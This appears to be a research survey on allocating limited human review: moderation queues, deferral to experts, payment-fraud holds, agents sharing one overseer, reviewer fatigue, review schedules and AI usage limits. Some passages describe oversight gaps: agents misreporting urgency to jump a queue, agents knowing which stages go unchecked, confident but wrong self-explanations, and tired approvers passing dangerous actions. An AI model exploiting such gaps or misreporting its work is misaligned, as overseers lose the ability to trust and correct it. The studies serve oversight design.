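Lykouris and Weng prove these results and report that, in simulations, their rule also outperformed rules that ignore congestion. They assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that a post gets the same number of views in every period. If a post gets most of its views in the first hour, delaying its review does more harm than their model accounts for.

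### What the classifier learns from reviews

Meta has said that it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. A post that nobody reviews gives the classifier no label to learn from, so a platform that reviews only the posts that most need it now may make worse decisions later.

Lykouris and Weng show how this can happen with text posts and videos. The platform knows that half the text posts are harmful. Of the videos, 95% are harmful, but the platform starts with no video labels and keeps every video up. A bonus for untried options, like the router's bonus for rarely used models, isn't enough here because a video's lifetime is only 1/96 of a text post's, so even an optimistic estimate of the benefit of reviewing a video is small. Reviewers keep taking posts from the text queue because it stays longer than the video queue, and they almost certainly never watch a video. The platform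 therefore keeps videos up at an average loss of 0.95 per period, compared with 0.05 if it removed them all.

Reviewing one video would reduce losses only slightly on that video but much more on later ones. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue that holds one post at a time. A post can enter only if the evidence leaves real doubt about whether posts of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers always take this post first. The number of these extra reviews grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods, so they eventually use a very small share of review capacity.

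Learning adds to average regret, mainly through a term proportional to Kℓ/√T, where T is the number of periods and ℓ is now the longest lifetime. With few types, regret again grows with about the square root of the lifetime once T exceeds ℓ^1.5. For a lifetime of 10,000 periods, this threshold is a million periods, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A platform with thousands of types would need much longer, so a further version groups types that take a similar time to review and learns from features they share.

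Another approach is to set some reviews aside purely for measurement. Lykouris and Weng argue that this can waste capacity when the number of posts fluctuates. But it suits a firm that wants to know how far it can trust an automated system on each of many tasks. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed budget of human labels among such tasks. Their main example is a survey in which a language model predicts people's answers and a smaller number of real answers correct its errors.

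Some questions need more human labels because the model's predictions explain less of the variation in people's answers. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to label, the best number of labels for each is proportional to the square root of its unexplained variance. In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, this variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the question with the most unexplained variance should get about three times as many labels as the one with the least. With only those two questions and 100 labels, the best split is 24 and 76. Splitting the 100 labels equally would be about as accurate as using 79 labels in the best proportion.

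The firm doesn't know these variances in advance. Ye and colleagues use each new label both to improve the estimate and to learn how far off the model's predictions are. Their method assigns the next label to the question where it could plausibly reduce the error most for its cost. They prove that, for one version of the method, the loss from not knowing the variances falls roughly as the inverse square of the budget.

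In tests on synthetic data, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On the survey, which had 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it needed up to 4.5% fewer. The survey test used real answers from an existing dataset, so it doesn't show what a firm would save while running a survey. The method helps most when tasks differ widely in difficulty, importance or cost. It is designed to estimate the average for each task accurately, so a platform could use it to measure the classifier's error rate in each language but not to choose which posts to correct.

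### Language models that share a busy expert

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a queue-dependent deferral penalty to language models. A model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence score. The system then either returns the most common answer or sends the question to an expert, who is always right but may be busy.

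Their experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to consulting the expert, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. One question arrives each round, and the expert finishes one with probability 0.35. The best rule defers a question if the model's chance of being wrong is greater than the consultation penalty plus the penalty for the extra waiting. In the last round, with b questions already waiting, the penalty for the extra waiting is 0.03 × (b + 0.65)/0.35.

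| Questions waiting | Cost of extra waiting | Total cost of deferral | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 18% |

In earlier rounds, the calculation must also account for later questions. Saketos and colleagues prove that the threshold never exceeds the 69% in the first row.

The model's accuracy at each confidence score is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from questions that the expert has answered. If the system used the average so far, a few lucky answers could make it stop deferring questions with a certain score, and it would then get no more data to correct the estimate. The method, called KL-PBD, instead uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence. In a run of 100,000 rounds, it puts the model's accuracy at a given score at only about 50% after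 20 correct answers out of 20, and at about 71% after 40 out of 40.

This caution works without a special queue for labels, probably because all deferred questions share one queue that holds at most eight. Few labels can be missing at any time, whereas in the video example reviewers could neglect one type forever. Saketos and colleagues prove that regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds if the model's accuracy at every score is clearly above or below the thresholds. Otherwise, regret grows at most about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

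They tested the method on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, other mathematics problems from NuminaMath and medical questions from MedMCQA. Qwen models generated the answers, but the researchers simulated the arrivals and the expert. On the mathematics problems, a rule that treated the confidence score as accurate did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 rounds.

The score was almost useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Trusting the score without adjustment led to 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. That version had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, as little as a quarter of the original's, so the original consults the expert more than it needs to. Rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse when the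 expert was slow. When the expert could answer a question every round, no queue formed, so taking it into account brought no benefit.

### A total budget or a long-run share

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) limits total spending on human review over the whole period, so reviews can be saved for when they are most needed. A platform with 240 reviews for the day could use 60 of them in one busy hour, which a team that handles 10 posts an hour could not do. No post has to wait for a reviewer, so the benefit needed to justify a review depends on the remaining budget and time, as it did for the four audits.

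Reid and colleagues also assume that the outcome of every decision becomes known, whether a person or the model made it, which makes learning easier than it is for a moderator. An investment firm, for example, sees how all its purchases perform. Even when it follows a person's advice, it may be able to check how the model's choice would have performed.

They adapt a method for bandits with knapsacks, prove bounds on its regret against the best fixed policy that keeps to the budget on average, and test it on simulated and real data. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, object that the method assumes too simple a relation between a case's features and an expert's performance. Their own method instead limits the number of times a developer consults experts while training a deferral rule. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40%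 of the consultations.

A hospital may instead want a radiologist to read 10% of scans and a model to read the rest. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study such long-run shares and prove that the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a shadow price. If the radiologist has a 95% chance of reading a scan correctly and the model has a 90% chance, but the radiologist's shadow price is 0.08 higher, the model should read it.

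Wu and colleagues estimate these prices with a "virtual queue" for each person or model. The radiologist's queue rises by 0.9 for every scan she reads and falls by 0.1 for every scan that goes to the model, though never below zero. Her price is the length of this queue times a fixed penalty. This is dual descent again, with the penalty as the step size. In tests with language models and with labels from human annotators, the method was more accurate than assigning cases at random in the same proportions.

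No scans wait in the virtual queue, so it can't show whether the radiologist has time for another one this afternoon. A limit on her long-run share of scans may protect her from months of overwork, but a hospital with sudden surges would also need to track how many scans are actually waiting.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

Late review can still limit the harm from a post, but it may achieve nothing for a payment. Brazil's central bank operates Pix, a payment system that settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, each within seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of fraud on this system. Victims can ask for their money back, but in 2025 the recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value in accepted claims. In one case from the central bank's training material, the first accounts to receive stolen money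 passed it on within two to four minutes. Once a victim has noticed and reported the fraud, notifying another bank takes a further one to three minutes.

The paying bank can let a transfer pass, block it or hold it for an analyst. A hold lasts at most 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and the transfer then goes through unless an analyst has refused it. In the simulator, blocking a legitimate transfer harms the customer by R$50 plus 2% of the amount.

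Because of the deadline, alerts expire when a team falls behind. Suppose 12 alerts an hour reach analysts who can handle 10. The queue grows to about five alerts, which is half an hour's work, and then about two alerts an hour expire. If analysts work in order of arrival, timing determines which transfers escape review, regardless of their risk. The bank would do better to hold fewer transfers when the queue is long, so that analysts have time for the ones where their judgement matters most.

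Staffing can matter even more. In the simulation, 52% of alerts expired under one fixed rule. Scheduling the same total analyst hours to follow the daily pattern of transfers cut this to 2%, because analysts' spare time in quiet hours can't be saved for busy ones.

The simulation gave weaker support to rules that respond to the queue. With a full team, a fixed rule that could also block transfers did better than a queue-aware one. Halving the team removed this advantage. The shift towards the queue-aware rule was about 11% of the value taken from victims, and its direction was the same in all 20 pairs of runs. Ten new runs did not confirm an early sign that the queue-aware rule would do better with two thirds of the team. A rule that responds to the queue may therefore add little when there are enough analysts or when the system can act safely without them.

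Zeimarani and colleagues calibrated the simulator to central bank statistics. It reproduced the 2025 recovery rate to within 0.6 percentage points but not the figures for February to April 2026, when banks were moving to new recovery procedures. The researchers also warn that the simulated losses are optimistic, partly because no public data show how much fraud real scoring systems prevent. As in the other deferral studies above, the results don't come from a trial with a working review team, whose members may tire or disagree.

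Payments also differ from posts in where labels come from. A victim may report a transfer that went through, but the bank may never learn whether one it blocked was fraudulent. A bank that blocks aggressively will therefore collect less evidence about its mistakes, just as a platform does when it leaves a type of post unreviewed. Reports can also be slow. In the simulator, about a third of victims belong to a group that typically reports within 20 minutes, while the rest typically take five days.

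Criminals could also exploit a rule that lets transfers through when their holds expire. They could fill the queue with small, suspicious transfers, then send a large one that no analyst would reach in time. Rejecting transfers when their holds expire would prevent this, but legitimate payments held for review would also fail whenever the team fell behind.

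## One person answering several AI agents

Two coding agents are working for the same developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing an online checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and the developer can answer only one question at a time.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses an example from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Unlike a post in a moderation queue, which waits until a reviewer reaches it or it expires, an agent may find the missing answer itself in old emails, tests or records. It can also carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

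### Searching, working or asking

In Wang and colleagues' model, time is divided into periods, each long enough for an agent to do one search or one unit of other work. An agent finishes its task once it has the missing information and has done all the other work. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. After asking, an agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The model assigns a penalty to every search, question and answer, and to every period in which a task remains unfinished. The aim is to minimise the expected total penalty.

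A search can fail because the records don't contain the information or because the agent missed it. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1−α)^k / [1 − p + p(1−α)^k]

For example, if there are 1,000 tasks, with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the records contain the answer for 600 of them, and the first search finds 300. Of the 700 tasks left, 300 still have an answer in the records, and the second search finds 150 of those, a success rate of 21% across the 700.

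| Failed searches | Chance that the records contain the answer | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

Suppose an agent has asked its question and has no other work. The person is available half the time, and the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer and 0.1 for each search. A successful search avoids an answer and an average wait of two periods, for a total saving of 3. Searching is therefore worthwhile while its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3%. This holds until five searches have failed.

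When the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is no more than 1.5, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can give an agent more reason to ask early, even though it can stay busy while it searches. In their example, the records contain the answer with probability 0.5, and a single search shows whether they do. An interruption costs 1, and the other costs are as before. The table compares the expected total cost of two plans.

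| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When the agent has one unit of work left, asking at once becomes the better plan, because the agent can do that work while the person answers, but a search would take up the whole period. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

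The saving here is small, and the reversal happens only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. A manager who judged agents by how rarely they ask would therefore penalise some that use the person's time well.

### Which question to answer first

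The person could rank the waiting questions by urgency, or by how likely each agent is to find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and one search again settles whether the records contain the answer. The penalty for each period of delay is 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search succeeds with probability 0.75 for A, 0.10 for B and zero for C.

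| Questions waiting | Total cost if A comes first | If B comes first | If C comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent question, while B's agent searches. If C is added, the person should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. If the person answered A first, B's search would probably fail, and both B and C would then need answers.

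Finding the best plan for many tasks means considering every combination of their states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly. For every pair, it calculates a "price of shared attention", which is how much worse the pair does with one shared person than with one person per task.

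For example, suppose two agents can't work until a person answers their questions, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. This delays the other task by two extra periods on average, which loses 2 units of value.

The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the costs of the separate tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the questions, searches and work that minimise the immediate cost plus this estimate. The pairwise prices act as a shadow price on the person's time because they account for the delay each answer causes to other tasks. In the three-task example, the policy correctly answers B first, since at most two questions remain after that and it has already solved every pair.

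The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When three or more do, its cost is at most twice the optimum if no search can succeed and the person must answer every question. If searches can still succeed, Wang and colleagues have no general bound. They offer a check for individual cases, but it takes about as much computation as finding the exact optimum.

Looking only at pairs of agents can also hide a bottleneck. In one example, 12 tasks each have nine periods of other work, and the person is always available. Any two agents can get their answers long before they need them, so every price starts at zero, but the person can't answer 12 questions in nine periods. If the policy waits when waiting and answering look equally good, the total delay cost is 163, while the minimum is 114. Wang and colleagues therefore make the policy break ties by answering, which is optimal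 in this example.

### Simulations and a test with language models

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, few enough for them to calculate the optimum. The policy's cost was above the optimum by 0.07% on average and 1.87% in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking the most urgent question first and 31% lower than asking in random order. Its cost was also 29% lower than that of a rule that let each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

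Most of these savings came from weighing the cost of a search against the cost of a question, not from the price of shared attention. With every pairwise price set to zero, the same policy was still only 1.24% above the optimum on average. The prices matter more when many agents share one person. In larger simulations, they reduced costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

The researchers also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. For each purchase, the agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, but it didn't know the latest acceptable delivery time. Before finding out, it could extract the suppliers' quotes and calculate their full costs. Each search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one held the real requirement and the rest were decoys, such as old drafts. A script stood in for the person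 and always gave the right answer. The table shows the average cost over ten groups in each setting.

| Chance that the person is available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Same policy without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

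The bottom row shows how the prices change an agent's behaviour. A first search had a 24% chance of success. For an agent with nothing else to do, success would save an answer costing 0.5 and an average wait of four periods, so the search was worth about 1.1 to that agent, less than its cost of 1.5. But success would also spare another waiting task four periods of delay, which raises the search's value to about 2.0. Agents searched 3.6 times per group and asked three questions when they had the prices, compared with no searches and all four questions when they didn't.

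In that setting the prices saved 11.2% on average, but the saving had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the ten groups, because costs depended mainly on when the person happened to be available. The model predicted a saving of 9.4%, a steadier estimate as long as its assumptions hold.

### Wrong answers, wrong probabilities and misleading reports

The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 purchases and never mistook a decoy for the real requirement, so the study provides no evidence of how much harm mistakes would do. An outdated record can be worse than a failed search, because the agent withdraws its question and the person never learns of the error. In the first example, suppose one in ten answers found by searching is wrong and repairing each mistake subtracts 20 from the value of the search. A successful search is then worth 1 on average instead of 3, and the agent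 should stop after three failures instead of five.

The policy also needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, it did at most 0.74% worse than the optimum on average, but its worst result was 10.3% worse. That happened when they underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, and in that test the version without prices did better. Real availability is also less regular than in the model. A person may answer several questions in one sitting and then be away for hours, so agents should have their questions ready when the sitting starts.

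In the model, a central controller has accurate information about how urgent each task is and whether each search succeeded. If agents supplied this information themselves, a false report could change the order of answers. In the example with delay costs of 4 and 1, an agent that reported 5 instead of 1 would get the first answer. The urgent task would wait two extra periods on average, and the total cost would rise by 6.

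Agents can also give wrong reports without any strategy behind them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. One said that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time, and that the errors were hard to notice because the agent sounded so confident.

### Reviewers who tire

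Many agents must also wait for approval before a risky action, such as deleting files or releasing code. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard program that gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews, called their capacity, and each review after that lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65.

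Turan applied this model to 125 coding actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The guard itself lets dangerous actions through if it sends too few for review, and the tired reviewer approves them if the guard sends too many.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
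|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing a harmless action can therefore considerably increase the number of dangerous actions missed later. Suppose the reviewer is already tiring and will see 20 more dangerous actions before reliability reaches its minimum. One extra routine review raises each dangerous action's chance of getting through by two percentage points, which adds 0.4 missed dangerous actions on average. A reviewer still well within capacity has no such reason to skip routine reviews.

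These results come from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that more reviews can lead to worse decisions depends entirely on that assumption. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break. The percentages in the table depend on a deliberately difficult set of actions, which the guard was bad at sorting, and on one person's judgement of which were dangerous. When a language model labelled the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the labels agreed only moderately. The best share of actions to review could be quite different for another guard or team.

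The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed limited the attention they gave to agents. They rarely watched agents at work. When reviewing the results, they often treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that code was correct, or skimmed. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews make it plausible that a large volume of output leads to shallower reviews, but they didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts missed or whether reviewers became less reliable with each review.

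### When to review a long task

An agent that writes a long report or builds a website may need several reviews along the way. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study where to place a fixed number of reviews. They assume that the person can't write down everything they want in advance, so the agent's work drifts further from what the person wants with each stage that passes without a review. A review brings the agent back on course and corrects part of the earlier work.

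If reviews take almost no resources, the gaps before them should be nearly equal. Suppose the error is 1 in the first stage after a review, 2 in the second, and so on. Two gaps of three stages then have a total error of 12, while gaps of two and four stages have a total of 13.

But later reviews usually take more effort, because there is more to read. Luo and Ding prove that in this case the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the task goes on, which generally means reviewing more often near the start. The table applies their formula to ten stages and three reviews, assuming each review halves the error in the stages since the previous review. It measures the effort of reading in units of the error in the first stage after a review.

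| Cost of reading one stage | Best stages for reviews | Stages left unreviewed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6 and 9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2, 5 and 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 3 and 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |

The rule doesn't limit how many stages can follow the last review. In the bottom row, nobody checks the last seven stages, which would be dangerous if they included a payment or the release of new software. Luo and Ding suggest placing the last review at the end of the task and applying the rule to the others. An agent that knew a fixed schedule could also tell which stages nobody would check, a weakness shared by hospital audits on fixed days.

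Luo and Ding ran two small tests in which language models played the agent, the reviewer and the judge. In the first, agents wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers. Reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 led to an average score of 5.06 out of 10, compared with 5.01 for stages 2, 5 and 8 and 5.05 for stages 7, 8 and 9. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in each score. The clearer benefit of reviewing after stages 1, 4 and 9 was that it required less reading, 1,122 tokens compared with 1,180 and 1,797 for the other two schedules.

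In the second test, agents built ten web pages. Reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave a score of 7.74, compared with 7.56 for stages 2, 5 and 8, which Luo and Ding call the "uniform" schedule, and 6.58 for stages 7, 8 and 9. However, reviewing after stages 1, 4 and 9 gave 7.04, less than the uniform schedule. Of the five schedules with reviews, only the late one breaks Luo and Ding's rule that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter. Even the uniform schedule follows it, with gaps of 2, 3 and 3. The tests are therefore better evidence against leaving every review until late than for any particular uneven schedule.

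Developers' experience partly fits the theory. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, which supports the assumption that later reviews take more work. But one developer said an agent had gone off course and didn't recover when corrected, so they had to stop it and start again, whereas Luo and Ding assume that every review gets the agent back on course equally well.

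### Authority and review capacity

An organisation can let agents do more work without having more time to review it, so *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two quantities. The share of each type of task that agents may handle is α, and the review budget is B. With K reviews for N outputs, the reviewer can check a share K/N of the outputs.

In Azevedo's example, an agent gets 55% of outputs right, the reviewer corrects 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the target is 80% correct. Reviewing every output would fix 65% of the 45% that are wrong, a gain of about 29 percentage points. The target requires a gain of 25 points, so the reviewer must check about 85% of outputs. With time for only 50 reviews per 100 outputs, quality would be about 70%. To reach 80% with 50 reviews, the organisation would have to limit the agent to about 58 outputs or find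 a better agent or reviewer.

Azevedo sometimes conflates authority with review, calling α an "oversight burden". The formula for α gives the most weight to tasks that the agent gets right about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much to tasks it gets right 99% of the time. This weighting makes sense for dividing review effort, because a reviewer would rarely find an error in tasks with 99% accuracy, but it is an odd way to decide how much work to hand over.

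The paper more usefully distinguishes an agent's accuracy before review from its accuracy after review. If an agent is right 67% of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who saw only the 90% figure might give the agent more authority and cut the reviews that made the agent look reliable.

Azevedo tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions that the agents don't adapt to the reviewer and that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however many outputs there are. The kind of fatigue that Turan assumes could make the target in the example unreachable. If checking 85% of outputs reduced the share of errors that the reviewer corrects from 65% to 55%, quality would be just below 80% even if the reviewer checked every output and still corrected 55% of errors.

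## Usage limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

Subscribers to OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude pay a fixed monthly fee. Until they reach a limit, another request costs them nothing, so the fee doesn't discourage requests of little value. Both companies therefore limit each subscriber's usage.

Computing capacity, like a reviewer's time, can't be saved for later, but subscribers can save their weekly allowance for later in the week. If too many of them use what they saved in the same hour, the company runs short of chips. Neither company has published the internal rules behind its limits, so the limits are not evidence that either one calculates a shadow price. They do mean that each request a subscriber makes leaves less for later use.

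### Five-hour and weekly limits

In 2025, according to Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, Pro subscribers had a usage allowance that reset every five hours, and the company could add weekly or monthly caps to manage capacity. By March 2026, a weekly limit also applied. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* calls the allowance a "conversation budget". The allowance covers ordinary chat and the coding tool Claude Code, and how fast it runs down depends on the conversation's length, the model and the effort setting.

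OpenAI has used the same two kinds of limit for Codex and ChatGPT Work, a tool for longer projects. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* explains that a five-hour window starts with the first message after the previous window ends, and that a user under both limits needs some allowance left in each to continue.

Suppose the weekly allowance is ten times the five-hour allowance. Someone who uses up two five-hour windows every weekday gets the whole weekly allowance. Someone who works only on weekends and uses up three windows each day gets 60% of it and loses the rest. With only a weekly limit, that person could use all of it in two days.

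The five-hour limit caps sudden demand on the company. If 1,000 subscribers to this plan all start work on Monday morning, they can use at most 1,000 five-hour allowances in the first five hours. Without that limit, they could use up to 10,000.

Users can partly get around the cap by choosing when a window starts. In *ChatGPT Plus Codex limits penalize honest weekend open-source use*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes starting at about 7 p.m., using up the allowance in less than three hours and having to wait until midnight. Under OpenAI's rule, one short message at 4 p.m. would have made the first window end at 9 p.m. The user could then have started a second window and worked almost until midnight without a break.

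### The shortage of computing power in spring 2026

Limits matter more when capacity is scarce. Over two months in early 2026, the hourly rent for one of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times. CoreWeave, which rents out such chips, had already raised its prices by more than 20% and started asking smaller customers to sign up for three years instead of one.

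Businesses mostly use OpenAI's models through its API, which connects the models to their own software. API use rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up other projects because it didn't have enough computing power.

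The rental prices are the best evidence of a shortage, because token use could grow quickly even at a company with plenty of chips, and a company may close a product for reasons other than a shortage. The rental price is also the closest public figure to a shadow price, the value of an extra hour of computing. But it applies to chips rented at short notice, and an extra hour may be worth much more or less to a company with long-term contracts.

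Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April, and its service became less reliable. In the 90 days to April 8, its API was available 98.95% of the time, or down for nearly 23 hours. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, which would allow 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. The head of the software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model but switched his company's agent to OpenAI's because of the outages.

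Higher subscription prices would also have reduced demand, but Hindustan Times points out that raising prices is risky while AI companies are competing fiercely for users. Tighter limits leave the advertised price unchanged and affect only the people who reach them.

### Anthropic's peak-hour rule

In March 2026, Anthropic first encouraged people to work at quieter times by doubling usage limits outside peak hours until March 28. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic also blocked third-party tools that imitated its official software to get around subscription limits.

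Later that month, Anthropic made free, Pro and Max users go through their five-hour allowances faster during peak hours, which were 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Their weekly limits stayed the same. In a notice that Geeky Gadgets quotes, Anthropic estimated that about 7% of users would reach session limits they wouldn't have reached before. It advised people to move heavy background jobs to other hours.

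The notice doesn't give the rate. Suppose each unit of work counts double at peak times and a session allowance is 100 units.

| Work wanted in one session | Counted off-peak | Counted at peak | Work left undone at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 units | 60 | 120 | 10 units |
| 100 units | 100 | 200 | 50 units |

For someone who will use the whole allowance, this rule means giving up more later work for each unit done early. If a session runs from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m., one unit of work at 10 a.m. uses as much allowance as two units at noon, so it is worth doing only if it is at least as valuable as those two units. The light user in the top row loses nothing, which may be why Anthropic expected the rule to affect so few people. If the weekly limit still counts each unit once, the heavy user can make up the lost work later in the week.

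The 7% is Anthropic's own forecast, and it measures the share of users affected rather than the share of computing. A small group of heavy users could account for a large share of the load, so the rule may have relieved the shortage more than one would expect from that figure.

The effect also depended on where people lived. The peak hours ran from 5 to 11 a.m. in California, 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and 1 to 7 p.m. in London, but fell at night in Tokyo.

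Users objected most strongly to the lack of warning. According to Geeky Gadgets, Anthropic had changed the limits some days before it explained them, and users complained of missed deadlines and stalled projects. Tighter limits at peak hours can move work to quieter hours only if users know about them before they start. One user wrote on X that they had reached a Claude Code limit in about 45 minutes after weeks without reaching one. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that capacity was limited and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

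### OpenAI removes and restores its five-hour limit

OpenAI responded to heavy use of its new GPT-5.6 models by dropping its five-hour limits, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). The change took effect on July 12 and left only a weekly limit on Work and Codex, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Plus is getting throttled again*. On August 25, OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus, its $20 plan.

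*OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, by Mendes, quotes in full the two reasons given by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT. First, spreading out the load on its computers allowed OpenAI to keep the weekly allowance generous. Second, many Plus users were new or casual users who accidentally used up a week's allowance and were then confused. The limit helps these users spread out their usage, as pacing software helps advertisers spread out their budgets.

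Some users asked OpenAI to make the limit optional or to lift it at weekends, according to 凤凰网's *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026), a Chinese news report. An optional limit would still keep people from using up their allowance by accident, but it would spread the load much less because the heaviest users would turn it off. A weekend exemption is easier to defend. Anthropic's peak hours were all on weekdays, which suggests that its weekend demand was lower, and OpenAI's may follow a similar pattern.

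Others pointed out that Sottiaux had recently said OpenAI was not short of computing power. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI had enough capacity for an average hour but not for the busiest ones. However, OpenAI didn't restore the limit for its $100 and $200 Pro plans, whose subscribers have larger allowances and can strain the system in a short time. Digital Trends suggests the company wanted a clearer difference between the plans.

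凤凰网 suggests another possible reason, which OpenAI didn't mention. Some people buy cheap accounts that they expect to use for only a day. Without a five-hour limit, they can use a whole week's allowance before abandoning the account. One user claimed that the change in July had made these accounts five times as valuable. A five-hour limit reduces how much buyers can use in a day.

### Anthropic's weekly limits in September

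On May 13, Anthropic temporarily raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%. Five-hour limits stayed the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), so the increase helped only people who would otherwise have reached the weekly limit. The promotion was due to end on August 19, but Anthropic extended it.

On August 29, the company announced that it would "permanently" raise standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14, when the temporary 50% increase would end. The new limits were 25% higher than in early May but 17% lower than in August.

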